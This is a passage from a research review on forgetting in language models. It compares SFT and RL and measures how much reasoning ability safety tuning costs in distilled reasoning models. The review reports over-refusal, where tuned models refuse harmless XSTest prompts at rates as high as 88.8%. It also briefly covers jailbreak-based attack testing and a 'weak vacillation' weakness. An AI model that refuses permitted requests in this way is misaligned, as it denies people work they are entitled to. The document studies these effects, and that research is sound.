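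In the digit task, two perfect solutions can lie at different distances from the original network. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "0" a probability of 20%, and the odd digits 20% between them. The smallest change that makes it always right removes the odd digits and raises "4" to 75% and "0" to 25%. The divergence of the new network from the old is then ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" also produces a network that is always right, but its divergence is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

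RL tends towards the smaller change because it samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones in proportion to how often they already occur. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct model that diverges least from the starting model. They also computed labels for the digit task that keep this divergence as small as possible. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did, so the damage came from what the teacher wrote rather than from SFT as a method.

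Chen and colleagues attribute RL's low forgetting mainly to its use of on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most of their settings, and a simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's comparison between answers caused about as little forgetting. SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached a comparable or higher score on the new task with little or no forgetting.

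The two accounts overlap, since a model that learns from its own current answers usually stays close to the original model. They differ on how well divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. When they trained a small Qwen model on MMLU, SFT on its own earlier answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on another model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points. The weaker fit than in Shenfeld and colleagues' single-model study isn't surprising, because Chen and colleagues pooled several models and very different tasks and estimated each divergence from 100 examples. But it does mean that no particular divergence can serve as a general safety limit.

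In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either SFT or RL. They then compared the model's circuit, the set of attention heads on which its answers depend, before and after training. To find the circuit, they replaced each head's activity with its activity on an altered question and kept the heads whose replacement was needed to change the answer. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. The new circuit contained 52% of these heads after SFT and 68% after RL. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its outputs had diverged further from the original model's.

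This is evidence that KL divergence alone doesn't fully predict forgetting, but it doesn't refute the rule in *RL's Razor*, which concerns divergence on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks. Their RL run also started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. If anything, the result suggests that RL restored heads that SFT had displaced.

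The SFT circuit had about 265 heads, or 46% of all heads in the model, so a random selection of that size would contain about 46% of the original circuit, only slightly less than the measured 52%. The RL model's 68% is a clearer sign of preservation, since its chance level is 51%. One can't tell how much of the remaining difference reflects training without knowing how well two searches of the same unchanged model would agree.

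### What kind of ability disappears

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight were fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, eight on programming and three on estimating the nutrients in a described meal. Their general capabilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average, though such an average can combine quite different failures.

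That average gives equal weight to eleven measures, and the two largest falls come from the three nutrition models. The share of answers in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, and the share of non-food queries recognized as such fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. One nutrition model assigned a carbohydrate value to the message "Hello, world!". Without these two measures, the average loss is 23.7 points.

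The losses among the mathematics models are more informative about reasoning. SFT raised their average score on AIME 2024 from 11.3% to 56.0%, but their score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. One model solved a polynomial problem correctly but used a capital R despite an instruction to write only in lowercase. Other losses are harder to explain as formatting errors. The programming models' scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, fell from 95.9% to 62.2%, and one model lost 73.4 points.

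Tang and colleagues avoid much of the loss without further training. The fine-tuned model answers first, and its parent reads the question and that answer before writing the final response. They instruct the parent to trust the answer unless it finds a concrete error. This combination stayed within an average of 2.2 points of the parent on general capabilities and within 2.2 points of the fine-tuned models on AIME 2024. However, it leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and requires two models for every question.

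Chen and colleagues also found that training on a narrow task can change how a model answers unrelated questions. Before training, judges preferred the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's conversational answers to those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 41.6% of the time. This fell to 0.0% after SFT on 10,000 Countdown arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after RL on the same task. It seems more likely that the SFT model had begun to answer ordinary questions in the style of puzzle solutions than that arithmetic training had erased its knowledge of every other subject.

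### Forgetting during RL

Models also forget during RL, even when the task never changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual questions through RL on logic puzzles, mathematics and programming, comparing the model's current success rate on each question with its best so far. If the success rate rises from 20% to 90% and ends at 60%, the model has gained 70 points and then lost 30, but an ordinary benchmark average shows only the net gain of 40.

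For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, the attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, so the average score rose by only 10.7 points. Such losses look somewhat larger than they are because the calculation picks the best of several noisy measurements. Shen and colleagues also tested replay, which mixes the model's earlier correct solutions into the same RL training. With replay, the unrecovered loss fell to 4.5 points and the final score was 41.3% instead of 34.4%. Replay reduced the loss in seven of eight combinations of model and task, and this effect is more convincing than the absolute size of the loss.

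The forgetting happens partly because the questions useful for RL change during training. The dataset stays fixed, but as the model improves, different questions produce the mixture of right and wrong answers that GRPO needs. To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The same answers caused more forgetting in their original order in all six comparisons. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on programming, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

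The result from Shen and colleagues doesn't contradict the finding that RL forgets less than SFT. They measured losses on particular questions within one task, which a rising average can hide, while Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues measured losses on other tasks. But the result does make any later RL stage that includes both reasoning and safety harder to interpret. The model would stop solving some problems even without the safety examples, so a fair experiment needs a control that continues the reasoning RL alone.

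A KL penalty protected mathematical ability less than replay did. Shen and colleagues point out that the penalty usually measures divergence from the model as it was before RL, so it can't preserve solutions the model found later. Developers can avoid this weakness in safety tuning by using the finished reasoning model as the reference.

### Where RL changes the weights

Reasoning skills might survive later training if RL stored them in a few weights that the later training left alone. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had stayed effectively unchanged, including 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. SFT had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread across nearly all layers, so there is no separate reasoning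 module for a developer to freeze.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *The Path Not Taken*, using a measure better suited to the number format in which models store their weights. RL changed 8% to 64% of the weights, while SFT changed 81.2% to 99.4%. The comparison includes reasoning acquired through distillation and through RL. DeepSeek's distillation changed about 97% of the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When different teams then ran RL on the distilled model, the training changed between 46% and 64% of its weights.

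Many weights appear unchanged after RL training only because their updates were rounded away. In bfloat16, the usual number format, values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, while those near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. An update of 0.001 is therefore lost when added to a weight of 1 but changes a weight of 0.01. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL training in a more precise format, no weights stayed unchanged, and performance was the same.

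The location of the changes may be a more lasting difference between RL and SFT. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, some stronger than others. Its principal weights are the entries that are largest when one rebuilds the matrix from only the strongest patterns. Zhu and colleagues found that RL's visible changes avoid the principal weights, while SFT's concentrate on them. Rounding could also produce part of this difference, since it hides small changes to large weights. But RL also rotated the strongest patterns less than SFT did, and it performed worst when Zhu and colleagues restricted it to the principal weights.

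These measurements can support opposite conclusions about whether SFT overwrites skills learned through RL. If RL stores a skill mostly outside the principal weights and SFT mostly changes the principal weights, the two may interfere little. But SFT changes nearly every weight to some degree, and larger changes could swamp RL's small adjustments. SFT also alters the strong surrounding patterns that those adjustments depend on. The measurements show which weights each kind of training mostly changes, but not which effect dominates when SFT comes second.

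The amount of SFT probably matters as much as its location. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that SFT changed the weights moderately and fairly smoothly at first, but excessive SFT caused very large changes with sharp spikes. Subsequent RL changed the weights much less. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also found that SFT changed more weights than RL when training models to act in simulated environments. Still, the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the theoretical warning against judging forgetting by weight change. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure, compared with 96% for the divergence in outputs.

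### From these tasks to refusals

Safety tuning often uses much less data. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 to 13,000 examples, while In and colleagues used 1,000 for safety tuning. With batches of 64 and two passes through the data, 10,000 examples produce about 312 weight updates and 1,000 produce about 31. At the same learning rate, the weights can change far less with the smaller set, although more passes or smaller batches would narrow the gap. Safety tuning may also work with a lower learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the rate reduced forgetting but kept SFT from reaching the same score on the new task. A low rate could still be enough for safety tuning, because refusing may be easier to learn than Countdown, especially for a model that already refuses some requests.

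Divergence is harder to interpret in safety tuning because the training is supposed to change how the model responds to harmful requests. A model that refuses 20% of them and learns to refuse all of them must diverge from the original by at least ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61, on those prompts, however it words its refusals. Whether this affects mathematics depends on how far the change spreads to harmless prompts. *RL's Razor* found that divergence on a new task predicted losses on other tasks, but its new tasks were mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and Chen and colleagues' results show that the relation can vary between tasks.

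A one-line refusal contains few tokens, so training on it teaches a model little about how to write a long solution and, unlike training on the mathematical examples in *SRFT*, does not directly replace any of the model's derivations. But the model can also start giving short answers on other tasks, just as SFT on Countdown and on nutrition estimates changed how models answered unrelated prompts. If a reasoning model used a four-word chain of thought for algebra, its score would fall even if it could still do the algebra. Some researchers call this spurious forgetting.

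## Safety tuning of distilled reasoning models

The measured effect of safety tuning on distilled models ranges from halving a model's reasoning score to raising it slightly. Huang and colleagues reported the largest losses in March 2025. Between February and April of that year, three other teams released safety datasets made for reasoning models and reported little or no loss: *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) and *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) compared six kinds of safety data on the same models and found both outcomes.

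All five teams used SFT. In the table, "reasoning" is average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, and "unsafe" is the share of harmful requests the model answered unsafely. Each team chose its own benchmarks and safety tests, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between teams. "Qwen" and "Llama" refer to the models DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Study | Model | Safety data | Training | Reasoning, before → after (%) | Unsafe, before → after (%) |
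|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | 1,000 one-line refusals | SFT, 5 passes, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4 → 0.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | 1,000 reasoned examples from SafeChain | SFT, 5 passes, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4 → 30.8 |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 1,000 refusals with no reasoning | SFT, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 73.5 → 54.4 | 52.0 → 26.7 |
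| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 8B | 40,000 answers with no reasoning | SFT, 2 passes, rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.5 → 42.3 | 53.4 → 1.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 8B | 40,000 SafeChain examples | SFT, 2 passes, rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.5 → 54.3 | 53.4 → 37.7 |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | Qwen 7B | 1,000 STAR-1 examples | SFT, 5 passes, rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 60.4 → 57.4 | 54.6 → 6.7 |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 1,000 STAR-1 examples | SFT, 5 passes, rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 74.8 → 76.1 | 31.6 → 3.9 |
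| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | Qwen 7B | 15,000 reasoned refusals | SFT, 1 pass, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 59.5 → 58.5 | 54.5 → 1.5 |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 15,000 reasoned refusals | SFT, 1 pass, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 → 69.9 | 69.0 → 15.5 |
| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 1,000 reasoned refusals | SFT, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 73.5 → 73.4 | 52.0 → 3.3 |

### The large losses

The main model in *Safety Tax* was s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that had learned long reasoning by SFT on about 1,000 worked solutions. Huang and colleagues tuned it on two safety datasets of 1,000 examples each. They built the first, DirectRefusal, by taking harmful questions and refusals from an existing collection and giving every example the same chain of thought: "I should not answer this question!" They drew the second from SafeChain, in which several paragraphs of reasoning come before the response. They trained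 all the weights for five epochs (passes through the data) and mixed in no reasoning problems. The DirectRefusal run took about ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs.

After ten minutes of safety tuning with DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than it had before it was trained to reason at length. The ordinary Qwen model averaged 40.8% on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500. Reasoning training raised the average to 63.4%, and DirectRefusal then lowered it to 32.5%. On MATH-500, the number of correct answers rose from 326 to 458 after reasoning training, then fell to 244 after DirectRefusal.

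SafeChain's examples, which include reasoning, did much less damage, leaving the average at 56.3%. The largest drop was ten points on AIME, or three problems. But they also improved safety much less. On 1,000 unseen harmful questions, an automatic judge rated 60.4% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 30.8% after SafeChain and 0.8% after DirectRefusal.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model and LIMO, which had learned to reason from 817 examples. They measured reasoning only on GPQA.

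| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, every model lost at least 14 points on GPQA, and none scored above 40.4%, the ordinary Qwen model's score. Chance can't explain these losses, since the standard error on 198 questions is about 3.5 points. After fine-tuning on SafeChain, the R1-distilled model lost one point, answering 108 questions correctly instead of 110, which is indistinguishable from no loss. LIMO had the worst trade-off, because it lost eight points after fine-tuning on SafeChain and gave harmful answers slightly more often.

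In one example, safety tuning made a model's answer wrong without making the model refuse. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish "f word", a question their judge treats as harmful. The original model wrote more than 700 words of reasoning and found a correct answer. After tuning on SafeChain, the model reasoned much more briefly, still didn't refuse, and wrongly concluded that Spanish has no such word. A single example is weak evidence of how common this is.

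All three models were distilled, so these results measure how SFT on refusals affects a skill the models learned through SFT. Huang and colleagues also caution that they used only SFT for the safety stage, and that safety tuning with RL might give different results.

### The case for a negligible tax

SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 all criticize older safety datasets for consisting of short answers without a chain of thought. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue that such answers clash with a reasoning model's usual way of writing, and that this clash creates the trade-off between safety and usefulness. If they are right, training on safety examples written as long reasoning should make a model only slightly less useful.

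#### SafeChain

To build SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. Some are plainly worded, and others imitate jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek distilled from R1, answer each prompt five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled all five answers safe, and then picked one answer at random. More than half of the resulting 40,000 examples (22,112) respond to harmless prompts. The sample in *Safety Tax* came entirely from the plainly worded harmful prompts.

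After safety tuning, the average score on three mathematics tests and three programming tests rose from 53.6% to 58.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 48.5% to 54.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These gains are hard to take at face value because most start from strangely low scores. The Qwen model went from 39.0% to 63.4% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, but Wang, Tu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same model without safety tuning. The Llama model went from 5 to 13 correct answers on AIME's 30 problems, but Zhang, Zeng and colleagues measured 50.6%, or about 15 problems, for the untuned model. Jiang and colleagues generated one answer per problem and always took the most probable next token, so formatting errors or repetition could easily have lowered the starting scores.

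Scores on the less erratic benchmarks changed little. Both models gained a fraction of a point on LiveCodeBench. On MATH-500, the Qwen model gained 0.2 points and the Llama model lost 3.4.

Jiang and colleagues also found a large tax in a control that kept SafeChain's prompts but replaced the responses with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that writes no separate chain of thought. The Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, and the Llama model's fell from 40.4% to 17.4%. Since the prompts were the same, the responses must account for the difference. The GPT-3.5 answers also made the models much safer than SafeChain did. On StrongReject, a set of about 310 harmful requests, the Qwen model's share of safe answers rose from 36.4% to 95.2% with the GPT-3.5 answers, but only to 53.4% with SafeChain. SafeChain's low tax is less impressive given how little it improved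 safety.

#### STAR-1

Wang, Tu and colleagues wanted a small dataset that would make models much safer. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers wrote a policy for each category stating what a model should refuse and how. DeepSeek-R1 then received each request with the relevant policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. The method follows deliberative alignment, an OpenAI approach in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before answering.

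GPT-4o scored every example out of ten for safety, for use of the right rules, and for sound reasoning, and only 2,368 examples scored ten on all three. Wang, Tu and colleagues cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of categories and sources. They then trained all the weights for five epochs in batches of 128, or about 40 updates.

The share of safe answers rose to between 90% and 96% in all five distilled models tested. Average reasoning scores fell by 1.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.0 at 7 billion, 1.1 at 8 billion and 1.4 at 14 billion, but rose by 1.3 at 32 billion. The paper calls the decrease "marginal" based on the mean loss of 1.1 points.

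The gain at 32 billion parameters depends on which tests are included. The model's score rose by 7.4 points on HumanEval and 5.0 on GPQA Diamond, but it solved two fewer AIME problems. The 1.5 and 7 billion parameter models also each solved two fewer AIME problems, while the 8 billion model solved the same number and the 14 billion model solved one more. Because each model answered each problem only once, the AIME results are weak evidence of a loss in hard mathematics and no evidence of a gain.

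#### RealSafe-R1

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used a simpler method. They noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often identified the danger in a request during its chain of thought and then complied anyway. So they gave R1 only clearly harmful requests and told it to refuse whenever it recognized an obvious risk. After discarding responses without an explicit refusal, they had 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They argue that training on these examples should do little harm to reasoning because R1 also wrote the text from which the distilled models learned to reason, so the examples are close to what the models already produce.

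Researchers safety-tuned five distilled models for one epoch and reported that this did not make them less useful. Their published averages support this, but they include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Every tuned model improved on that test, by 3 to 8 points. Averaged over only the mathematics, science and programming tests, scores fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points at four sizes and rose by 1.2 points at 14 billion parameters. LiveCodeBench scores fell at all five sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Each of these drops could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all five are.

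The larger drawback of RealSafe-R1 was over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest measures this with questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. The 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 8.4% of XSTest's safe prompts before tuning and 88.8% afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase "slight", which understates it for both models. They suggest that it occurred because their data contained no harmless examples.

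STAR-1 caused milder over-refusal. Two of its models answered an average of only 68.9% of XSTest's safe prompts. When Wang, Tu and colleagues added 915 harmless requests worded like harmful ones to the training data, this rose to 78.1%. The average reasoning score also rose, from 56.3% to 57.2%, but the share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Sun and colleagues recorded no refusals of safe XSTest prompts after tuning on SafeChain, which has many harmless examples, compared with 30% after STAR-1 and 61% after RealSafe-R1. Mathematics benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, because their problems rarely look dangerous.

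### Six kinds of safety reasoning compared

The datasets differ in their prompts, size and filtering as well as in how they reason, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Zhang, Loye and colleagues came closer. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected responses to the same pool of prompts in six styles:

- *Default*: DeepSeek-R1 responds without special instructions.
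- *RealSafe*: R1 responds to the instruction that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had used.
- *Improved*: R1 must refuse as soon as it finds a violation, without considering other ways to help.
- *Short*: GPT-4o gives a brief reason and refuses.
- *Template*: GPT-4o checks the request against eight fixed categories of harm, then refuses.
- *None*: every example has an empty chain of thought and the same one-sentence apology.

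A classifier removed unsafe responses, and each style contributed 1,000 examples. Zhang, Loye and colleagues added the same 100 harmless prompts, with R1's answers, to every set. They then tuned DeepSeek's 7-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models and Qwen3-14B, a newer model that Alibaba also made largely by distillation. To test safety, they asked each model 50 harmful questions, both directly and through two automated jailbreak methods. These succeeded 58.8% of the time on average before tuning.

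| Style | Mean length (tokens) | Successful attacks (%) | Mean change in reasoning (points) | Largest loss in one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 566 | 40.8 | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| RealSafe | 435 | 11.5 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| Improved | 397 | 5.7 | −2.1 | 5.3 |
| Short | 155 | 6.8 | −1.1 | 4.4 |
| Template | 176 | 4.2 | −0.7 | 1.9 |
| None | 17 | 31.5 | −8.8 | 19.1 |

Long reasoning was not necessary for safety. The default responses were the longest and protected the models least, although a classifier had approved every one of them. Zhang, Loye and colleagues traced much of this to what they call weak vacillation, in which the model rejects the harmful request in its chain of thought but considers going along with harmless parts of it, such as a role the user has asked it to play. Filtering raised the share of responses with weak vacillation from 33% to 66%, because the classifier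 did not flag it as unsafe. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing other faults from the data didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the rate of successful attacks from 45% to 21%.

Responses with short reasoning, about 150 to 180 tokens, did no more harm to mathematics and programming on average than the improved responses, which were more than twice as long. The differences between the five reasoned styles are too small to rank them. The LiveCodeBench test had 166 problems with one answer to each, so its standard error is nearly four points.

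The largest losses came from refusals with no reasoning, but they were very uneven:

- The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 and from 71.7% to 52.5% on AIME. Its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly.
- Qwen3-14B kept its AIME score of 80.8% and lost 38 points on LiveCodeBench, from 63.9% to 25.9%.
- The 7-billion-parameter model kept its average reasoning score of 58.4%. It also remained as easy to attack as before, at 63.3%.

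The change in these models was more specific than damage to a general ability to reason, which would likely have hurt mathematics and programming together.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues conclude that the improved style leaves reasoning "largely unaffected". That holds for the two distilled Qwen models, but the Llama model lost 5.3 points on average, with a 7.4-point drop on MATH-500, and Qwen3-14B lost 3.4 points.

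In further tests, reasoning stayed stable with anywhere from 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Leaving out the harmless prompts raised over-refusal to as much as 54.7%. Learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ markedly lowered reasoning scores and made the models less safe. But all these tests used the 7-billion-parameter model, which had lost no more than a point under any of the six styles and may be harder to damage than the others.

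### The same datasets in other hands

Several teams retested earlier datasets when presenting their own. The table shows the change in average reasoning score from the same team's result for the untuned model, with losses as negative numbers.

| Safety data | Model | Makers' own result (points) | Later result (points) | Later test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | Qwen 7B | +4.6 | −0.7 | Wang, Tu and colleagues |
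| SafeChain | Llama 8B | +5.8 | −2.7 | Zhang, Zeng and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | Qwen 1.5B | −1.2 | −2.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | Qwen 7B | −3.0 | −4.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | Qwen 7B | −3.0 | +0.5 | Zhang, Loye and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | Qwen 14B | −1.4 | −4.7 | Sun and colleagues |
| STAR-1 | Qwen 32B | +1.3 | −2.9 | Zhang, Loye and colleagues |
| RealSafe-R1 | Qwen 7B | −1.0 | −0.1 | Zhang, Loye and colleagues |
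| RealSafe-R1 | Qwen 32B | −1.1 | −1.2 | Zhang, Loye and colleagues |

When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues averaged several answers per problem, they reproduced none of the gains reported by the datasets' creators. The Llama model's AIME score fell from 50.6% to 40.5% after safety tuning, where SafeChain had reported an improvement. With STAR-1, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 2.9 points instead of gaining 1.3.

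The most unfavourable results for STAR-1 come from Sun and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for SAVeR², their own RL method for safety tuning. Average scores fell from 45.9% to 43.5% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 61.5% at 7 billion and from 73.4% to 68.7% at 14 billion. Scores fell in fourteen of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The average loss of 3.7 points is twice what Wang, Tu and colleagues had found at those sizes. Sun and colleagues had a reason to prefer a weak baseline, as did every other team in the last column. But that incentive can't fully explain the results, because Zhang, Loye and colleagues were promoting a competing dataset when they found no loss from STAR-1 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

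Even before any safety tuning, the teams report AIME 2024 scores of 40.0%, 46.7%, 49.2%, 56.7% and 62.2% for the same model, the R1-distilled Qwen 7B. This 22-point spread is several times larger than any change in the table. Comparing each tuned model with the same team's baseline removes some of the problem, but tests whose baseline scores vary this much may not measure a three-point difference accurately.

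Results still vary most for SafeChain. Its makers reported a gain of about five points, but s1.1-32B lost seven points, and *Finding and Reactivating* reported a drop of roughly 20%. Results for refusals with little or no reasoning also vary widely, from no loss on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 31-point loss on s1.1-32B.

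## Why the measured losses differ so much

The studies of distilled models differ in the source of the refusals, the intensity of training, the grading method and the number of test questions, usually in several of these at once.

### Distance from the model's own writing

Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the tuned model already writes. This could explain why SafeChain, which another of DeepSeek's distilled models had written, harmed the reasoning of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model much less than that of s1.1-32B and LIMO. However, a model may also learn less from familiar text, since SafeChain improved the DeepSeek model's safety much less than that of s1.1-32B.

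*ThinkSafe* (2026) expresses the idea in terms of KL divergence. Suppose a filter accepts only safe responses to a harmful request. Among the probability distributions over accepted responses, the one closest to the current model keeps the relative probabilities that model already gives them. For example, if a model refuses 20% of the time, 15% politely and 5% bluntly, its closest safe version refuses politely 75% of the time and bluntly 25%, at a divergence of ln(1/0.2), about 1.61. Training the model to match a teacher that always refuses bluntly leads to a divergence of ln(1/0.05), about 3.00, and the extra 1.39 doesn't make it any safer. Whether the model's mathematical performance also changes has to be tested by experiment.

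In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the main model in *Safety Tax*. They used the datasets DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. R1-ACT, which In and colleagues built, has 859 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Its chains of thought restate the request, judge whether it is harmful, and then either stop or solve it. Xie and colleagues trained all the weights for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

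They then repeated the training on examples that the model itself had rewritten. They prompted it separately to put each chain of thought and each answer into its own words. If a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or discussed the rewriting task, they kept the original. Their benchmarks include GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, most with ten options. "Safe" is the average share of safe answers on three sets of harmful prompts.

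| Safety data | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
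| R1-ACT, original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the datasets recovered 30 of the 39 points lost to DirectRefusal and 21 of the 37 lost to R1-ACT, but only 3 of the 17 lost to STAR-1. Fine-tuning on the rewritten datasets still lowered scores by 9 to 16 points. The gain for STAR-1 is close to what a trivial change can produce. When Xie and colleagues changed "This is" to "Below is" in a rewriting prompt for DirectRefusal, the average moved by 2.2 points.

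The pattern held for the larger s1.1-32B. DirectRefusal lowered its average on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and AIME 2024 from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version lowered it only to 60.1%. In another test on s1.1-7B, Xie and colleagues kept the total at 600 DirectRefusal examples and increased the share of them that was rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

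Rewriting the safety examples clearly helps with DirectRefusal, but reducing distance may not be the reason. Xie and colleagues measured distance by comparing each tuned model's MATH-500 answers with the untuned model's, using four measures of similarity in wording or meaning. Similarity and accuracy fell together. But a model that stops solving problems will write different solutions whatever made it stop, so this correlation is weak evidence about the cause. A more direct test would compare the probabilities the untuned model assigns to the original and rewritten safety examples.

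The rewritten examples may not even be closer to the way the model reasons. In the STAR-1 sample that Xie and colleagues print, the original chain of thought begins "Okay, so the user is asking" and includes a "Hmm", while the rewritten one is terse and labels its decision and plan. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both STAR-1 and the solutions from which s1.1-7B learned to reason, so the original is probably closer to how that model reasons. In the DirectRefusal sample, the rewritten chain of thought is still a single sentence. But the thousand examples no longer all share the same sentence, and that variety alone could explain much of the recovery. Liang and colleagues' theory that a teacher's uniform wording causes the damage would predict this.

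Zhang, Loye and colleagues' comparison of six styles also counts against distance as the main cause. Three of their four models had learned to reason from R1, so refusals written by GPT-4o should have done more damage than refusals written by R1. Yet GPT-4o's two reasoned styles did about as much damage on average as R1's three, and only the fixed apology with an empty chain of thought did much harm. Calling that style the most distant would make "distance" mean little more than the absence of reasoning.

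### How much training the model received

Xie and colleagues also varied the number of original DirectRefusal examples. As the number rose from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%.

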